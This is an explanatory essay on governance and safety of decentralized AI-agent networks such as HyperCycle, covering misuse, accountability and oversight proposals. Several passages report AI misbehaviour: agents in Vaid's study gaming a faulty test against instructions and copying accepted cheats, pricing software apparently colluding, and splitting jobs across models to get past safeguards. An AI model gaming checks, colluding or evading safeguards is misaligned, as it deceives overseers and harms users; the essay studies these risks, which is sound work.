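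A network that relies on resold services may not get the best models, because companies do not have to sell them. A laboratory that built an AGI could keep it private and use it to build a better one, while the network went on buying the older version. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, if progress then became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happened to everyone else. It could also choose whether to share its power. If progress stayed slow, a lead of a few months would matter much less, and the network would have more time to catch up.

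### Whether a balance would last

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, doubts in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that many AIs with different owners would keep each other in check for long, even if the network arrived in time. More than 70 percent of Ethereum's validators once used the same program, Prysm, which gave it a great deal of influence over the network. Its share later fell below 45 percent, but only because people noticed the problem and deliberately worked to fix it.

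Buterin worries that the strongest AI could improve itself and very quickly pull ahead of the others, and that once AIs were more powerful than people, nobody could restore the balance. Saliba expects the combined network to stay ahead of any one member, but that depends on the other members improving fast enough together.

The Prysm case gives Saliba's argument some support, because Ethereum's users reduced the program's share by persuading one another, without a binding vote. But they had time to do so, and Prysm could not improve itself.

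## Misuse, proliferation and accountability in networks with many owners

Even a network that nobody has captured can do harm in normal use. If an agent helps a criminal or makes a serious mistake, somebody has to notice it, stop it and compensate the victims. The best argument for centralized control is that everyone knows who is responsible for doing this.

### What an accountable operator can do

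A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can refuse to help a customer build a weapon, and can close the customer's account. If the model gives dangerous medical advice, engineers can correct it for every user at once. In an emergency, the company can switch the model off. If the company's carelessness harms people, they know whom to sue, which gives the company a reason to take care.

Regulators and courts can put pressure on a company even if it isn't virtuous, because they know where to find it. This argument comes from work on AI in general, not from replies to Saliba, but it applies to his network too.

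On HyperCycle, each owner has these powers only over their own agent. An owner who refuses a job cannot stop the buyer from asking someone else, and an owner who corrects a faulty agent cannot correct the copies other people run. Saliba also does not want anyone to be able to switch off the whole network.

### Who should have dangerous capabilities

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states should keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists, much as they do with enriched uranium. It gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. A similar group with an AI to guide it through designing and spreading a pathogen could do far more damage.

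Defenders would have AI as well, but Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in some fields. A new virus can spread while scientists are still working on a treatment. An attacker needs to find only one software hole that the defenders haven't closed, and power grids and water systems may run for years with known holes, sometimes because the supplier has gone out of business.

An attacker may need to be ahead in only one field, and only briefly, which is a problem for Saliba's idea that a world at level 99 could restrain an attacker at level 63. Goertzel accepts this. He expects a network with thousands of independent observers to respond well to attacks, but admits that even the fastest response cannot undo the release of a pathogen.

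Hendrycks and colleagues do not want a single controller either. They reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because rival states would feel threatened and try to sabotage it. They also favour spreading technologies that help defenders more than attackers. They object to the spread of dangerous capabilities, and many people can own AI services without having the most dangerous ones.

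In Saliba's example of a business that resells Microsoft's text-reading service, Microsoft keeps the model and can still screen every document. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this kind of screening to DNA-synthesis companies' checks for orders of known pathogens. A network made up entirely of such services could have a million owners and still keep its safeguards.

However, the safeguards would be weaker than in direct sales, because Microsoft would see the reseller's account but not the customers behind it. A criminal could also divide a job between several services. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people can combine models that are safe on their own to get around each one's safeguards, for example by splitting a cyberattack into steps. A market where strangers trade tiny jobs is well suited to such splitting.

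Models with open weights are harder to protect against misuse, because the developer cannot see what people ask them or withdraw them once they are published. The developer can try to leave out dangerous knowledge before publishing, but some of it is hard to separate from useful knowledge. Hacking, for example, draws on general programming skill, which few developers would want to remove.

Anyone with the weights could also try to train the missing knowledge back in. HyperCycle accepts both open models and closed services, so its protection against misuse depends heavily on which ones its owners connect.

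### Schmidt's warning

In his interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Saliba also discussed Eric Schmidt, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* and former chief executive of Google. Saliba said that Schmidt had predicted systems of many communicating agents and was terrified of them, but only because he assumed they would be centralized. Saliba expected Schmidt to support a decentralized version once he knew about it. Saliba did not quote Schmidt's warning or say where Schmidt had made it.

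*Superintelligence Strategy*, published the following year, warns that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. Spreading such agents among more owners would make this more likely.

Saliba also said that Schmidt did not know HyperCycle existed and would probably find out only once it was fully decentralized. By then, nobody could stop the network, even if Schmidt's fears were justified. In the same interview, Saliba said that anyone who knew how dangerous decentralized AGI can be would be frightened, and should be.

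### Failures between agents

Agents can also cause harm together when none of their owners intends it. Hammond and colleagues divide these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. When the two had to clear a road together, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each trained copy had learned its own country's rules, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

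In a conflict, agents with different goals all end up worse off than they need to be. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which 15 language models managed shared resources, such as a lake full of fish. Even the best models kept the resource from running out in only 54 percent of cases. Newer models may do better, but a network of profit-seeking agents would give them many chances to make the same mistake.

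Collusion is the most difficult of these failures for Saliba's argument, because his main safeguard is that owners will not agree to do harm. When German petrol stations adopted pricing software in 2017, profit margins rose by 28 percent in places with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high together. If so, the owners did not need to agree to collude.

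### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. Vaid told the agents not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could still cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

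When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When they could see a teammate's cheat that the automatic checker had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks, each with 256 agents, including one planted cheater. Each agent could see six neighbours' work. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. It reached only 12 percent when planted honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the checker had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was labelled "accepted", compared with 20 percent if it was unlabelled.

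None of the 17 experiments, which used 20,111 agents in total, tested whether ownership matters. At least four-fifths of the agents ran on the same OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems. A network whose owners chose different models might behave very differently. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents like this could slow the spread of cheating. But if a million owners all chose a model that copies cheats, separate ownership alone would give little reason to expect better behaviour.

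HyperCycle's agents sell services to each other and don't need to see each other's work, which may protect them. The risk would be greater if they could see which methods earned money, because a cheat that passed the buyer's check would earn the full price. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and buyers on HyperCycle could do the same.

### Three hired agents and one wrong dose

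Suppose a Canadian pharmacy uses an AI agent to prepare a leaflet for an imported children's medicine. The agent hires a second agent in Brazil to read the scanned Italian original, a third in Germany to translate it, and a fourth in Singapore to turn the doses into a table. The Brazilian agent misses a decimal point and reads 0.5 millilitres as 5. The other two agents make no further mistakes, but the wrong dose ends up in the leaflet, and a child receives ten times the proper amount.

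If everyone has kept their files, an investigator can probably trace the mistake to Brazil, where the decimal point disappeared, by checking the files against the hashes that the sellers submitted to the network. But if the Brazilian owner has deleted the file, nobody can recover it from the hash, and the pharmacy's copy may be the only evidence. The owner may also be hard to find. Saliba told The Jim Rutt Show that the devices trading with each other can be anonymous or use pseudonyms.

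The Brazilian owner could stop the agent. If they did not respond, HyperCycle could presumably remove it from the registry, and a cloud company could shut down its server. But copies elsewhere might keep making the same mistake, and there might be no list of the other pharmacies that had used the agent. A single company providing the whole service could warn all its customers.

Working out who should pay is harder. Hammond and colleagues explain that liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and that courts have said little about what users and developers should expect AI agents to do. The Brazilian owner might say that the pharmacy should have checked a medical dose, and the pharmacy might say that it paid for an accurate reading. The payment record would show that the reading agent did the job and received 0.01 cent, but not whether the owner or the pharmacy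 was careless.

The existing rule of joint and several liability could help the child's family. It lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of the parties responsible, who must then seek contributions from the others. The family would probably sue the pharmacy, since it is easy to find and has a licence to protect. The pharmacy could then pursue a stranger in Brazil over a job worth a hundredth of a cent, but it might not find the legal fees worthwhile.

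If a single AI company ran the system, the family would at least have one company to question and one set of records to request. That would not remove all of the uncertainty. Hammond and colleagues say it can be unclear who is liable even when only one agent is involved.

### Whether locking AI up would be safer

Goertzel replies that keeping AI secret gives no robust protection against terrorists, because spies can steal it and rivals can work out how to copy it. He allows that secrecy might work if AGI needed enormous computing facilities and nobody ever found a way to shrink it, or if a worldwide surveillance regime monitored everyone. He expects the first condition to fail and does not want worldwide surveillance.

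He may be right that secrets will leak, but a delay can still be valuable. If a laboratory kept a dangerous hacking model to itself for six months, software companies could use the time to fix the security holes the model had found. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose controls on AI chips, such as making them report their location and stop working if smuggled abroad. These controls would matter much less if AGI could run on ordinary computers, as Goertzel expects.

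Saliba's better argument is that whoever deploys an AI decides what to use it for, and the deployer may be an army or a company with harmful aims. Filters that stop customers from misusing an AI don't stop its operator from doing so. How safe an accountable operator is depends on who holds it to account. A pharmacy has to answer to a court, but a government using AI to spy on its opponents may control the court as well.

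The case for decentralization therefore depends heavily on which misuse one fears most. An accountable operator protects well against a lone criminal but poorly against a hostile state that runs the AI itself. A network that nobody can stop offers less protection against the criminal, but it could help people whom the state wants to silence.

### Adding rules to the network

Some researchers accept much of Saliba's prediction without accepting his view of governance. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may first emerge from many specialised agents that hire each other, none of them an AGI on its own. They work at Google DeepMind, one of the laboratories Saliba hopes to draw into his network. They suggest that such a system might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could watch the dealings between agents without understanding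 what goes on inside one machine.

To make this possible, they would place the agents in a controlled market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls such markets "sandbox economies". It distinguishes permeable ones, which can trade with the human economy, from impermeable ones, which are closed off and suit risky experiments. Tomašev and colleagues prefer a permeable market with checks on everything that goes in or out, because a sealed one, though safer, would be much less useful.

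Several of their rules would have helped with the leaflet:

- Every agent would have a cryptographic identity, recorded in a central directory and tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. The family's lawyers could then find the Brazilian owner.
- Tamper-proof logs would record what each agent did and the main reasons for its decisions, so deleting a file would not hide the mistake.
- Before taking on a high-risk job, an agent would deposit a bond. If an independent AI overseer found that it had been negligent, the money could go to the victim.
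- Circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, would slow or pause agents when monitors detected a dangerous pattern. They would be more useful against a fast-spreading failure than against one wrong number.

Bonds are poorly suited to Saliba's tiny payments. At 0.01 cent a page, an agent would have to read 10 million pages to earn back a $1,000 bond. Limiting bonds to high-risk jobs would help, but someone would have to decide which jobs, such as reading a page of a medicine leaflet, were high-risk. Safety checks also cost money, so agents that run them could lose business to agents that don't. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay more for agents with safety certificates, but admit that risks are often hard to estimate in advance.

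Work on common standards for identity has begun. In July 2026, ITU (2026) announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. The group plans to develop shared definitions, digital credentials and security tests, and to hold its first meeting in Paris in November 2026. Earlier, Arnaud Taddei, who chairs ITU's security standards group, said in *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs* that there was "absolutely no model" for securing agents in a way that works across different systems.

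The UN's digital agency cannot make anyone adopt its standards. The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) reported that the agency had published no standards for this project by July and that no company had committed to using them. China had already issued national standards for how agents identify themselves.

These proposals differ in how much central authority they would bring back.

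| Proposal | New authority it needs | Could several bodies share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Common identity standard | Almost none while it is voluntary | Yes |
| Identity tied to a legal owner | Someone to check owners and cancel false identities | Yes, if they accept each other's checks |
| Safety certificates | Inspectors, and someone to license them | Yes, inspectors could compete |
| Bonds | Someone to hold the money and judge disputes | Yes, buyer and seller could choose a judge |
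| Circuit breaker for the whole market | Someone who can pause other people's agents | Only if they can act together quickly |

Saliba could accept a voluntary identity standard without giving up much. He could also let buyers demand certificates or bonds, since each node would still set its own rules. However, a compulsory link to a legal owner would end anonymous trading, and a market-wide circuit breaker would let someone stop the network, which he has tried to rule out.

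Tomašev and colleagues accept that their system needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people or the AGI itself might capture it. Whoever captured it could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons. They want several independent bodies to oversee the market, which would make capture harder. But if those bodies all had to agree before pausing a dangerous agent, the agent would have more time to do damage.
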